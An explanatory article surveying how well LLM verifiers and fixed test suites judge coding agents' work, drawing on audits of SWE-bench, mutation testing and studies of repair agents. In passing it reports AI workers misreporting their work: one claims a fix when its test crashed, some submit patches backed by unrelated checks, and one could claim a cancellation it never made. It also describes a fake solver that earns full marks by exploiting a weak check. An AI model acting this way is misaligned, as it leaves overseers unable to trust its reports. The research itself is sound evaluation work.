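# How Reliable Are LLM Verifiers That Judge Agents' Work, Compared with Fixed Test Suites?

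## What is a model verifier, and how does it differ from a fixed test suite?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools. It opens files, runs commands, queries a database or clicks through a desktop, then uses the results to choose its next step. When the agent stops, someone or something has to judge whether the task is done. For software, people usually use a fixed test suite, a set of executable checks written in advance and run unchanged on every candidate solution. A newer method is to use a model verifier, another language model that reads or runs the work and returns a verdict. The agent whose output it judges is called the worker.

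Suppose a household-budget program has an export command that writes every expense to a spreadsheet, and a user asks for a `since` option that leaves out expenses before a chosen date. The worker reads the code, edits two files and submits a patch, a text file listing the lines to add and remove. The program's test suite is a set of short functions, each of which feeds the program a known input and raises an error if the result differs from the expected one. A new test might enter three expenses, from January, March and May, export everything since 1 March and check that the spreadsheet has two rows. Older tests check that a plain export still writes all the rows.

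Now suppose the patch compares dates as text. That works for dates in the form 2026-03-01, which sort correctly as text. But if a bank's file records an expense as 01/05/2026, the export wrongly omits it. If the tests contain only the first form, the patch passes and the user gets a spreadsheet with that expense missing.

### How a test suite scores a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, set out the scoring recipe that many later benchmarks for coding agents inherited. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from 12 open-source Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's test files. For each of these they ran the tests twice, before and after applying the human developer's solution, and the two runs yield two lists:

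- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the solution is in. They stand for the requested change.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both times. They stand for everything that worked before and should go on working.

The benchmark excludes tasks with no fail-to-pass test, which are useless for scoring, and contains the remaining 2,294. To score a worker, the benchmark restores the old code, adds the tests, applies the worker's patch and runs the test files. The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. A missing test counts as a failure, and a patch that will not apply scores zero. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presents a subset of 500 tasks screened by human developers, explains that the worker never sees the tests.

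In the budget program, the three-expense test is fail-to-pass because the old export command has no `since` option, so the call crashes. The plain-export tests are pass-to-pass.

The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so a single test often decides whether the requested change counts as made. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the benchmark runs only the tests in files that the original developer's test changes touched. A patch that breaks something elsewhere in the project can therefore still count as resolved.

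This method suits feature requests less well than bug fixes. A bug report usually describes an existing call that misbehaves. In OpenAI's example, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the fail-to-pass test runs exactly that input. A feature introduces new names, which anyone writing a test in advance has to guess. Jimenez and colleagues therefore removed tasks whose tests call functions or classes introduced by the developer's solution, since no worker could know those names. This is fair to the worker, but it presumably also reduces the number of tasks that most resemble feature requests. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classifies 9% of SWE-bench Verified tasks as feature requests and 87% as bug fixes. Later benchmarks fill some of this gap. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists FEA-Bench, which focuses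 on implementing features across a whole repository.

### Three ways to put a model into the check

Papers on coding agents often classify checks by whether they run code. *SWE-RM* (2025) separates execution-based checks, which rely on unit tests, from execution-free ones, which rely on a model's score. This division is useful for estimating cost, but it groups test suites written by developers with tests improvised by a model. Reliability depends more on what stays fixed and what evidence the verdict is based on. By those criteria, there are three kinds of model-based check.

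**A reading-only verifier** receives text and runs nothing. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes its verdict as a function J(x, C), where x is the work under judgement and C is the context it is given, such as the request, a scoring guide or a log of the worker's steps. The verdict can depend only on x, C and what the model already knows from training. Given the budget patch, the verifier may well notice that the code compares dates as text, but it can't find out whether any stored expense uses the bank's format unless that fact is in the prompt.

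For desktop tasks, the judge is often given screenshots, and the same limit applies. *OpenComputer* (2026) describes a judge that sees only a small part of a terminal and has to infer the rest, while a hard-coded check reads the application's state directly. The judge can request more screenshots from the recording, but it cannot inspect the machine itself.

**A tool-using verifier** gathers evidence before it decides. You et al. describe a loop in which the verifier chooses an action based on the information it has, receives an observation, updates that information, and eventually stops and issues a verdict. Their category extends beyond tool use to panels of models that examine one another's reasons. For the budget patch, a tool-using verifier could open the user's data file, find the bank's dates and run the export on them.

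Two recent verifiers gather evidence before they judge. *Dockerless* (2026) judges patches by exploring the repository through tool calls, whereas the earlier trained verifiers it cites score a patch from a fixed prompt. Its subtitle calls it environment-free, which illustrates that a verifier can use tools without running the program. *VeriCUA* (2026) checks the work of desktop agents. After the agent finishes, the verifier inspects recorded steps or the machine itself, and each result helps it choose the next check. It stops when it has settled the hard requirements or used up its inspection budget.

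**A generated checker** is a program that a model writes to check work on one task. The model takes no part in running it, so the checker behaves like a fixed test suite. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an agent the same instruction and environment that a worker would get and have it write a checker that returns pass or fail. They then freeze the checker and run it on every candidate for that task.

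Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) stress in *Veritas* that the model has to write the checker before any worker has attempted the task, and that the checker will later run on different evidence from what the model sees while writing. In their experiments, the checker receives the patched repository for coding tasks; the final state of the file system for terminal tasks; and the messages plus the database before and after for τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. A worker can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, so Zhang and colleagues instruct the model to let the database comparison override the conversation whenever both are relevant to a requirement.

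| Check | What is fixed | What can vary between runs | Evidence behind the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test suite | The tests and their expected results | Nothing by design, though timing or network faults can intrude | How the program behaves on the inputs in the tests |
| Reading-only verifier | The prompt, the supplied text and, if pinned, the model version | The reasoning and the verdict | The supplied text or images |
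| Tool-using verifier | The instructions, the tools and the inspection budget | Which checks it makes, in what order, when it stops, and the verdict | The supplied text plus whatever its tools return |
| Generated checker | The program, once written | Nothing by design, but a second attempt at writing it can produce a different program | The inputs that the program receives when it judges |

Real systems mix features of fixed test suites and model verifiers. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), one model explores the repository and writes a list of criteria, each weighted from 1 to 3. A different model then reads each patch and marks every criterion 0 or 1, and the patch's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. The criteria are as fixed as a test suite, but the grader judges the patch by reading it, without running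 it, and its marks could differ if it graded the same patch again. The grader also doesn't see the worker's reasoning, because earlier research had found that such reasoning can unduly sway a verdict.

### Repeatable verdicts and correct verdicts

A test suite has the advantage of giving the same answer each time it checks the same work. Model verifiers do not reliably do that, even when an engineer removes the obvious sources of randomness. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's word choice least random. The model judged the same two answers to each of 50 prompts ten times. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 prompts, and the mean flip rate over all 50 was 6.4%. At temperature 1.0, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found flip rates of about 14% for two judges over 29 tasks. In both trials, the judges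 chose the better of two responses rather than deciding whether a patch worked, so the figures are only a rough guide to how unstable a pass-or-fail verdict on an agent's work would be.

But a repeatable verdict can still be wrong. OpenAI describes a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn in which a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument. The fail-to-pass test requires the repaired code to raise a deprecation warning with one exact wording. The user's report doesn't mention a warning, and the developers agreed on the wording in a discussion the worker cannot read. A worker that makes the argument function properly will therefore fail the test on every run.

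A fixed test suite can also pass incorrect work, and it repeats that error on every run. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examines a task about missing values in the plotting library seaborn, where either of two inputs might contain them. The test covers only the case where both do, so it can pass a patch that leaves the other cases broken.

Rerunning a model verifier can expose an unreliable verdict, because its answers may disagree, whereas rerunning a wrong test doesn't reveal the error. An executable check isn't necessarily repeatable, though. Yin and colleagues reran each benchmark's original checker from the same reset state before trusting it, and Zhang and colleagues include agreement across three runs in their conditions for certifying a task.

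### Four outcomes, and the trouble with "false positive"

A pass-or-fail check, whether it uses tests or a model, has four possible outcomes. It can accept a correct output, reject a wrong one, accept a wrong one (a false accept), or reject a correct one (a false reject). The budget patch with its text dates is a false accept, and the scikit-learn case is a false reject. To count these outcomes, a researcher needs reference labels, which are verdicts treated as true, but these labels also contain errors. A checker can also crash or time out without returning a verdict, and Yin and colleagues give it no credit when that happens, whether the output is correct or wrong.

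Published work names these errors inconsistently. Yin and colleagues treat a valid solution as the positive case, so a false positive is a wrong output that passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* uses the term the same way. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines a model judge monitoring live transaction agents, a positive is a reported defect, so a false positive would be a good output that the judge flags. OpenAI uses "false positive" for sound benchmark tasks that its screening removed. A "5% false-positive rate" can therefore refer to a different error in each work. From here on, "false accept" means a wrong output that the check passes, and "false reject" means a correct output that it fails.

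### How far an acceptance can be trusted

Someone who receives an accepted output wants to know how likely it is to be correct. That quantity is the precision of acceptance, q, and it depends on three numbers:

- p, the share of the worker's outputs that are correct
- a, the share of correct outputs that the check accepts
- b, the false-accept rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts

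Correct and accepted outputs make up pa of the total. Wrong and accepted outputs make up (1 − p)b. Precision is the first as a share of both:

q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Take a verifier with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, and give it 1,000 outputs from each of two workers.

| | Worker correct 60% of the time | Worker correct 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 540 | 180 |
| Correct, rejected (false rejects) | 60 | 20 |
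| Wrong, accepted (false accepts) | 80 | 160 |
| Wrong, rejected | 320 | 640 |
| Precision of acceptance | 540 of 620, about 87% | 180 of 340, about 53% |

The verifier is the same in both columns, but its approval is decent evidence that the stronger worker's output is correct and barely better than a coin toss for the weaker worker's. The difference follows from the rewritten formula, q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × a/b. Approval multiplies the odds that an output is correct by a/b, here 4.5, whatever the starting odds. This raises the odds from 1.5:1 to 6.75:1 for the stronger worker, and from 1:4 to 1.125:1 for the weaker one. For 87% of the weaker worker's accepted outputs to be correct with the same a, the false-accept rate would have to fall from 20% to about 3.3%.

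Overall accuracy reflects almost none of this. The verifier gives the right verdict on 86% of the stronger worker's outputs and 82% of the weaker worker's, a gap most people would consider small.

The raw pass rate is also misleading. The verifier passes 34% of the weaker worker's outputs when only 20% are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the extreme case of a judge that calls every response correct, so its pass rate is 100% whatever the true share. If a and b are known, a correction from 1978, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, recovers the true share. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the same sum that forms the denominator of q. In the symbols used here, it is p = (pass rate − b) / (a − b). For the weaker worker, that gives (0.34 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.2, which matches the true share. The correction can't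 help in a case that *Catching One in Five* reports, where the judge flagged nothing, because reweighting zero flags can't reveal how many defects the judge missed.

This arithmetic optimistically assumes that a and b stay the same from one worker to the next. A stronger worker's remaining mistakes may be subtler, more like the text-compared dates than a missing option, in which case b would rise as p improves. The arithmetic also changes if a worker can resubmit until something passes. Published values of a and b describe the mix of outputs on which they were measured, so a team that switches to a new worker needs to measure them again.

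## How often do fixed test suites give the wrong verdict?

Researchers often take the reference labels for coding tasks from a fixed test suite. If the suite passes the budget patch that compares dates as text, and a model verifier rejects it, the verifier's correct verdict is counted as an error. Test suite errors therefore affect anyone who relies on the tests, and also distort every comparison that treats the test results as correct.

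### Wrong patches that pass

Three coding agents (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands) each attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) collected the 877 patches that passed the tests.

The researchers began by running all of each project's test files, not just the few that SWE-bench uses. They counted a patch as wrong if at least one test passed with the developer's solution and failed with the agent's. To rule out tests that fail at random, they reran those tests 20 times on the developer's solution. They also ignored tests of coding conventions, such as checks for stray spaces at the end of a line. This left 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%. One, for the web framework Django, encoded session data in a way that the project's existing decoder couldn't handle. A developer had already written a test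 that exposes this error, but it is in a file that SWE-bench doesn't run for that task.

To find mistakes that no existing test catches, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff. It gives a language model the agent's patch, the developer's patch and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes under one patch and fails under the other. PatchDiff runs each candidate test 20 times on both versions and keeps it only if it passes every time on one and fails at least once on the other. Running the code therefore shows whether the model has found a difference between the patches, and the model never judges which patch is correct.

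PatchDiff found such a test for 260 patches, or 29.6%. Not all of these are false accepts, because two correct programs can behave differently on an input that nobody specified. One researcher therefore inspected a sample of 77 and consulted a second about unclear cases. They judged 22 definitely wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

One wrong patch was for SymPy, which raised an error about imaginary coordinates when users created ordinary points with automatic evaluation off. CodeStory's patch skips the check in that mode, so SymPy now also accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates. One undecided case involved the plotting library matplotlib, where users couldn't save a figure object to a file. The agent's patch fixed that, but the reloaded figure no longer has its drawing canvas attached, as it does with the developer's patch. The issue doesn't specify which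 behaviour the user wants.

Wang and colleagues extrapolated from the sample, added 23 patches that only the full developer tests had caught, and estimated that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong. That inflates the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points (6.2 in the abstract, 6.4 in the body of the paper). The 11% figure looks more like a lower bound than a best guess. If all 51 undecided patches were wrong, the same extrapolation would give about 31%. The estimate also leaves out any wrong patch that passes every developer test and for which PatchDiff found no distinguishing input.

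In the earlier notation, this 11% is 1 − q, not the false-accept rate b. The tests rejected 623 of the 1,500 attempts. If all 623 were wrong, the tests accepted about 97 of 720 wrong patches, so b is about 13%.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks with weak tests instead of sampling patches. GPT-4o read the issue, the project and the existing tests, then wrote additional tests. Their system ran these on the developer's patch and on patches that agents had submitted, and two of the researchers reviewed the discrepancies. They identified 36 tasks with insufficient tests. Their main example is the seaborn task about missing values described earlier.

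Of the 36 tasks, 26 are in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and the added tests showed that 92 of the patches (15.7%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark, 170 of 599 passing patches (28.4%) on 23 tasks were wrong. Both percentages cover only tasks that Yu and colleagues had already found to have weak tests, so neither is the error rate for the whole benchmark.

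They also found errors in how SWE-bench reads test results. It works out which tests passed by searching a text log for patterns, and its parser mishandles entries that run over two lines. For one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. With a repaired parser, Yu and colleagues found 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified and 64 in Lite that the benchmark had wrongly passed. Weak tests and bad parsing together account for 345 wrongly passed patches across the two subsets, with some patches affected by both. Yin and colleagues also found a parsing defect in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

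### Patches that pass but that maintainers would refuse

Software maintainers ask for more than passing tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four active maintainers of the documentation generator Sphinx, the testing tool pytest and scikit-learn review 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

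The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. All of them pass the tests, and each was once good enough to merge, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is broken. METR uses the 68% as a baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the models' maintainer scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their test scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

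It is unclear exactly how many of these rejected patches are false accepts. Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, but METR charts the reasons without printing the percentages. A patch is a false accept if it doesn't fix the issue or if it breaks other code, but not if it works and only needs tidying because it is verbose or ignores the project's conventions. METR says the mix of reasons varies by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. The technology news site The Decoder reported that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style, but "many" could mean anything from a fifth of them to most of them.

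The gap also varied widely by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so part of that variation may reflect how strict each reviewer was. The reviewers also worked without the automated checks they would normally have, although METR told them that the patches had passed tests. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually get to revise. METR explicitly does not claim that the models couldn't meet the maintainers' standard.

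These results are consistent with PatchDiff's estimate. For agents of this period, probably between 11% and half of the patches that pass the tests don't work, and no one has a much more precise estimate.

### Correct patches that fail

The best-known evidence of false rejects is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

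That percentage overstates the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark, because the sample was chosen for repeated failure. A model may keep failing a task because the task is hard or because the tests reject good answers. If the engineers' judgements are right, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, since the 82 they identified make up that share even if the other 362 are all sound.

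In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require implementation details that the description doesn't specify. One task is to make pyreverse, a diagram tool that comes with the code checker pylint, read Python type hints. The tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention. If a working solution uses a different name, the tests crash before running any checks. Jimenez and colleagues tried to remove tasks like this when they built SWE-bench, but they missed this one, as did the human screeners for the Verified subset.

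In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests check functionality that the description leaves out. For example, one task is based on a SymPy pull request that fixed three separate issues with one function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models correctly fix the described issue and fail because of the other two. The remaining 5.1% of tasks had miscellaneous flaws.

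METR found that tests rejected good patches much less often. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task whose tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI asked whether a task's tests would reject good solutions, while METR asked whether they had rejected a particular good patch. A patch that fails an unfair test can also have real faults. METR's 31 patches also weren't a random sample, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate several times higher.

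A model can pass an unfair test for the wrong reason. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One Django task requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from later Django releases. An agent that read the description carefully but had never seen the answer would probably have failed.

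OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, as a replacement. It then audited the 731 public tasks of that benchmark as well, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and OpenAI had them reviewed in two ways:

- AI agents with access to the code and the test environment investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark.
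- Five software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This includes tasks whose tests check too little of the requested feature, so that incomplete work passes. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Excluding those tasks leaves roughly 25% of the benchmark broken according to the engineers and 23% according to the agent-assisted review. Most of the remaining broken tasks have overly strict tests, or descriptions that omit or contradict what the tests require. The two reviews therefore nearly agree on how many tasks are unfair to a correct solution.

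The audit may undercount tasks with weak tests for another reason. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a weak test that every attempt passes produces no such records. OpenAI doesn't describe a comparable review of the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

Models can also pass some broken tasks. The best models now pass 80.3% of the public tasks, but the engineers judged only 65.9% of tasks to be free of serious flaws. Even if a model with that score solved all of those, at least 14 points would have to come from tasks the engineers called broken.

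### How these errors get into a test suite

SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro reuse tests that developers wrote to check one particular change, which explains much of their strictness. But checks written specially for a benchmark can also be too strict. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote hidden checks for 23 tasks in which agents repair scientific software that no longer runs, or rebuild an engineering program from its specification. While building and auditing the checks, they logged 28 defects, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. In all but one case, they had at first blamed the model.

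Liu and colleagues found four error tolerances that were too tight to meet using the method required by the specification. They solved each case with that method and measured the error. Teams often validate a numerical check by running their reference program through it, but this can't show whether the required method is accurate enough to pass.

Other defects showed up when several models gave the same "wrong" answer. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that disagreed with the reference, which turned out to use a scale factor that the specification never defined. Such agreement is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the models or the reference is correct. In another case, four models agreed on a shape's area that differed from the reference value, but the reference was correct. The program that generated the reference had repaired a self-intersecting outline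 before measuring it, and the grading code hadn't.

One of the two false accepts came from a serious flaw in the check for a fluid-dynamics task. A 134-line program that simulates nothing could get full marks by evaluating formulas printed in the specification and reporting zero for a measure of its own error. The check took that value from the program's output without recalculating it. Liu and colleagues confirmed the flaw by renaming one output field in an agent's submission, and the submission then passed every check.

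They caution that their defect counts aren't comparable to failure rates. The 24-to-two split probably also reflects how people find defects. People have a reason to inspect a test when a strong model unexpectedly fails it, but a wrong output that passes looks like a success. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified has the same bias, since it started from tasks that a model kept failing. The published evidence therefore can't show whether test suites in general are more often too strict or too lax.

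### When a model disagrees with an automatic check

One way to look for missed false accepts is to give the passing outputs to a model verifier. Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) did this in *More with Less*, using translations of 30 small scientific programs between three frameworks for parallel computing. Two translation systems, each running on three different models, produced the translations. The automatic check was much less thorough than a test suite, because it passed any translation that ran without an error code and didn't print a failure marker.

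DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged 999 outputs, using the source program and what the translation printed when it ran. About 700 had passed the automatic check, and the model rejected 117 of those, or 17%. (The paper also gives 11.7%, which is the share of all 999.) Some of the rejections seem clearly correct. One translated program filled its output with zeros. Another printed PASS even though the translation had dropped the comparison PASS was supposed to report. The most common categories were placeholder code (31 cases), numerical errors (28) and skipped checks (25).

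Shen and colleagues report no human review of DeepSeek V4 Flash's verdicts. Its median confidence was 0.95, but that figure comes from the model itself. The model had also produced about a third of the translations, though there is no obvious sign that it favoured its own work. Among translations from the researchers' system that had passed the automatic check, it rejected about 19% of its own, 13% of GLM-5.2's and 9% of Kimi K2.7 Code's. But its own translations may have been worse, so these rates don't rule out leniency.

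The paper also reports no false negatives, meaning that the verifier never accepted an output the automatic check had failed. This is weak evidence that the automatic check is fair, because the verifier was instructed to treat any explicit failure indicator as decisive and to fail empty or truncated output. It therefore had little freedom to overrule a rejection.

A little algebra shows how much depends on the missing human review. Let w be the share of the 700 passing outputs that are really wrong. Let c be the share of those wrong outputs that the model catches, and r the share of correct outputs that it rejects by mistake. Then

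117/700 = wc + (1 − w)r

This single equation has three unknowns, so very different situations can satisfy it. The values of c and r below are made up for illustration.

| Wrong outputs caught (c) | Correct outputs rejected (r) | Wrong outputs among the 700 (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 8.4% |
| 60% | 2% | 25.4% |

So the true number of false accepts by the automatic check could be higher or lower than 117. If a request has a definite answer and the two verdicts disagree, one of them must be wrong, which tells a reviewer which cases to examine. Deciding which verdict to discard takes further evidence. Agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are right, because both can rest on the same mistake. For example, the text-date patch could pass the tests and also satisfy a verifier that isn't given the bank's file.

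PatchDiff and UTBoost provide better evidence because they don't rely on the model's opinion. The model proposes a test, running the test exposes a difference in behaviour, and a person decides what the difference means. Wang and colleagues still couldn't decide on two thirds of the differences they inspected. In those cases the request permits more than one behaviour, so no verifier can be right or wrong until someone decides which behaviour they want.

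Scoring a model verifier against test results penalizes it for rejecting wrong patches that the tests passed. If 11% of passing patches are wrong, a perfect verifier would reject that 11%, and every one of those rejections would count as a false reject.

### Which benchmarks have been retired or corrected?

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same, partly because of flawed tests. The other reason was that the frontier models it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, which means they had seen those tasks in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro but soon retracted the recommendation after its second audit, and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

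Yu and colleagues repaired the old benchmarks with added tests and a new parser, and released their code and data. On the recalculated leaderboards, 24.4% of the entries for SWE-bench Verified and 40.9% of those for Lite changed rank, and the top two agents on Verified were tied. Liu and colleagues fixed defects in their own checks, deleted a case whose threshold they couldn't show was reachable, and withdrew an earlier claim that the fluid-dynamics results showed agents writing genuine solvers.

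Repairs like these don't update already published results. A verifier's accuracy on "SWE-bench Verified" depends on which tests and parser produced the labels. If a paper doesn't specify them, readers can't tell how many of the verifier's apparent errors are caused by faults in the benchmark.

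## Can a model tell whether the tests cover the requested feature?

Weak tests do less damage if someone notices the weakness before trusting a pass. A model verifier could check for this by comparing the tests with the request and deciding whether a pass would show that the feature works. Models seem to do this moderately well by reading alone, but for part of this judgement, running the tests against deliberately broken code gives a firmer answer.

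### The steps of a coverage judgement

For the `since` option in the budget program, a careful reviewer would go through four steps:

1. Derive the obligations from the request. The export must leave out expenses before the chosen date and keep the rest, whatever format the stored dates are in. A plain export must still write everything.
2. Find a test for each obligation. The three-expense test covers the basic filtering and the older tests cover the plain export, but nothing covers the bank's date format.
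3. Confirm that each test reaches the intended code. A test that replaces the exporter with a simulated one reveals nothing about the real exporter.
4. Confirm that the assertion would fail if the feature were missing. A test that only checks that the export creates a file would pass with no filtering at all.

A verifier has to understand the request to work out its requirements and match tests to them. A verifier that can run the tests can observe whether a test reaches the code and whether its assertion would fail, while one that can only read has to predict both.

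Tests can miss the intended code in ways that are hard to predict. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a worker that edited Django's `call_command` function and used a name it had not imported. The test runner calls the same function when it starts, so it crashed before either of the requested tests began. The worker still reported that it had fixed the issue. In another case, a worker's script looked like a genuine test because it imported the real Django and entered its database layer, but a simulated fetch supplied the results, so the code that orders the query never ran.

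### Running code is not the same as checking it

Coverage tools report which parts of a program the tests run. Suppose that the filter in the budget program has three lines:

```python
def include(expense, since):
    if since is None: return True
    return expense.date >= since
```

The three-expense test uses expenses dated 10 January, 15 March and 20 May, exports everything since 1 March and expects two rows. This test and an older test of the plain export together reach 100% line coverage.

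Mutation testing is a more useful measure. A tool makes one small change to the code, reruns the tests and records whether any fail. Each changed version is called a mutant, and it survives if every test passes.

| Change to the last line | Rows exported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always return `True` | 3 | The test fails and detects the mutant |
| Replace `>=` with `<` | 1 | The test fails and detects the mutant |
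| Replace `>=` with `>` | 2 | The test passes and the mutant survives |

The surviving mutant would drop expenses dated 1 March, which the user presumably wants to keep. Adding a test expense with that date would expose the mutant without changing line coverage.

In *Covered Is Not Checked*, Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) measured how often the tests in 11 open-source Java projects miss a change in code they cover. At each two-way branch, they forced the program to take the opposite path and reran the tests that reached that branch. The projects' tests covered 32,944 branch outcomes, each of which is one direction at one branch. For 5,999 of them (18.2%), the program took a different path and no test failed.

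Even among the 2,609 methods where the tests covered every branch outcome, a third had at least one outcome that the researchers could reverse without the tests detecting it. For example, one method in a command-line library builds a text description of an option. Its tests run all eight branch outcomes but check only that the description exists and starts with a fixed prefix, so they miss reversals of seven of them.

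The 18.2% isn't the share of bugs that the tests would miss. Rahman and colleagues examined 22 of the unnoticed reversals. In 11, the program gave the same result for the inputs in the tests, so catching the reversal would take a new input rather than a stricter assertion. Eight changed the program's internal state but not the result that mattered. Only two produced a visible difference that the tests failed to check, and one was an artefact of the measurement. The measure does still reflect test quality, because when the researchers deliberately weakened the assertions, the gap grew in every project and the tests caught fewer unrelated faults.

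A verifier that only reads code might trace which branches influence the value in an assertion and conclude that the test checks those branches. On six of the projects, Rahman and colleagues compared their method with a tool that traces such influences automatically. The tool counted 2,531 branch outcomes as checked, but reversing 482 of them (19%) made no test fail. It also missed 4,763 outcomes whose reversal did make a test fail, partly because of its technical limits. So a verifier can trace the influences accurately and still be wrong about whether reversing an outcome would make a test fail.

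Mutation testing changes existing code, so it can't represent code the worker never wrote, which is a major limitation for feature requests. The text-date patch, for example, contains no line for the bank's format. A test suite could detect every mutant of that patch and still accept the patch, because the requirement to handle that format comes from the user's data, not the code.

### Would the test fail without the feature?

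The simplest way to check whether a test covers a bug fix is to run it on the old code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, give the example of a date-formatting routine that mishandles regional settings. The worker edits the routine and tests that its output is a string. The test passes, but it would have passed before the edit too, so it is no evidence that the worker fixed the bug.

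Xu and Wu examined 643 runs by GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 repair tasks. They recorded the checks that the model chose to run after its first edit, and reran each one on the original buggy code, the model's code at that moment and the developer's fix. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% carried no information about the reported bug.

That isn't necessarily bad practice, because a sensible programmer also runs tests to check that nothing else has broken. More worryingly, in 23.8% of runs without any feedback, the worker submitted a patch when its only passing checks were unrelated to the bug.

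Xu and Wu then tried telling the worker when its passing check had also passed on the buggy code. Compared with a generic reminder to reconsider the evidence, this reduced the rate of submissions backed by such checks by 7.8 percentage points, less than the 10 points they had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. They detected no change in how often the worker fixed the bug. With a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the generic reminder helped, but adding the result from the buggy code had no detectable additional effect.

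Old code is a poor comparison for a new feature. The old budget program crashes on any call that uses `since`, so a test that makes the call and asserts nothing would fail before the patch and pass after it. Xu and Wu set aside checks that can't run on the old code because they import something the worker just added. A better comparison is a stub that accepts the `since` option and ignores it. The three-expense test fails on the stub because it finds three rows, while the test with no assertion passes.

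### The flush case

Even a test that fails without the feature can accept a patch that doesn't provide it. Gao found an example in Django, which sends the output of its commands through a wrapper around the real output stream. A stream may hold text back until a program flushes it, so a command that prints "Working..." before a long job calls `flush()` to show the message immediately. In the reported issue, calling `flush()` on the wrapper didn't flush the stream underneath.

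Two small open models each attempted a repair under two sets of conditions. Devstral Small 2 made the wrapper's `flush()` flush the stream, as the developer's fix does. Qwen3-Coder-30B produced the same wrong patch both times, which made the wrapper flush the stream after every write but left `flush()` itself ineffective.

Django's official test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again and then checks whether the stream has received a flush at any point.

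| Action in the test | Correct patch | Qwen's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Write "Working..." | No flush | Flush |
| Call `flush()` | Flush | No flush |
| Write "OK" | No flush | Flush |
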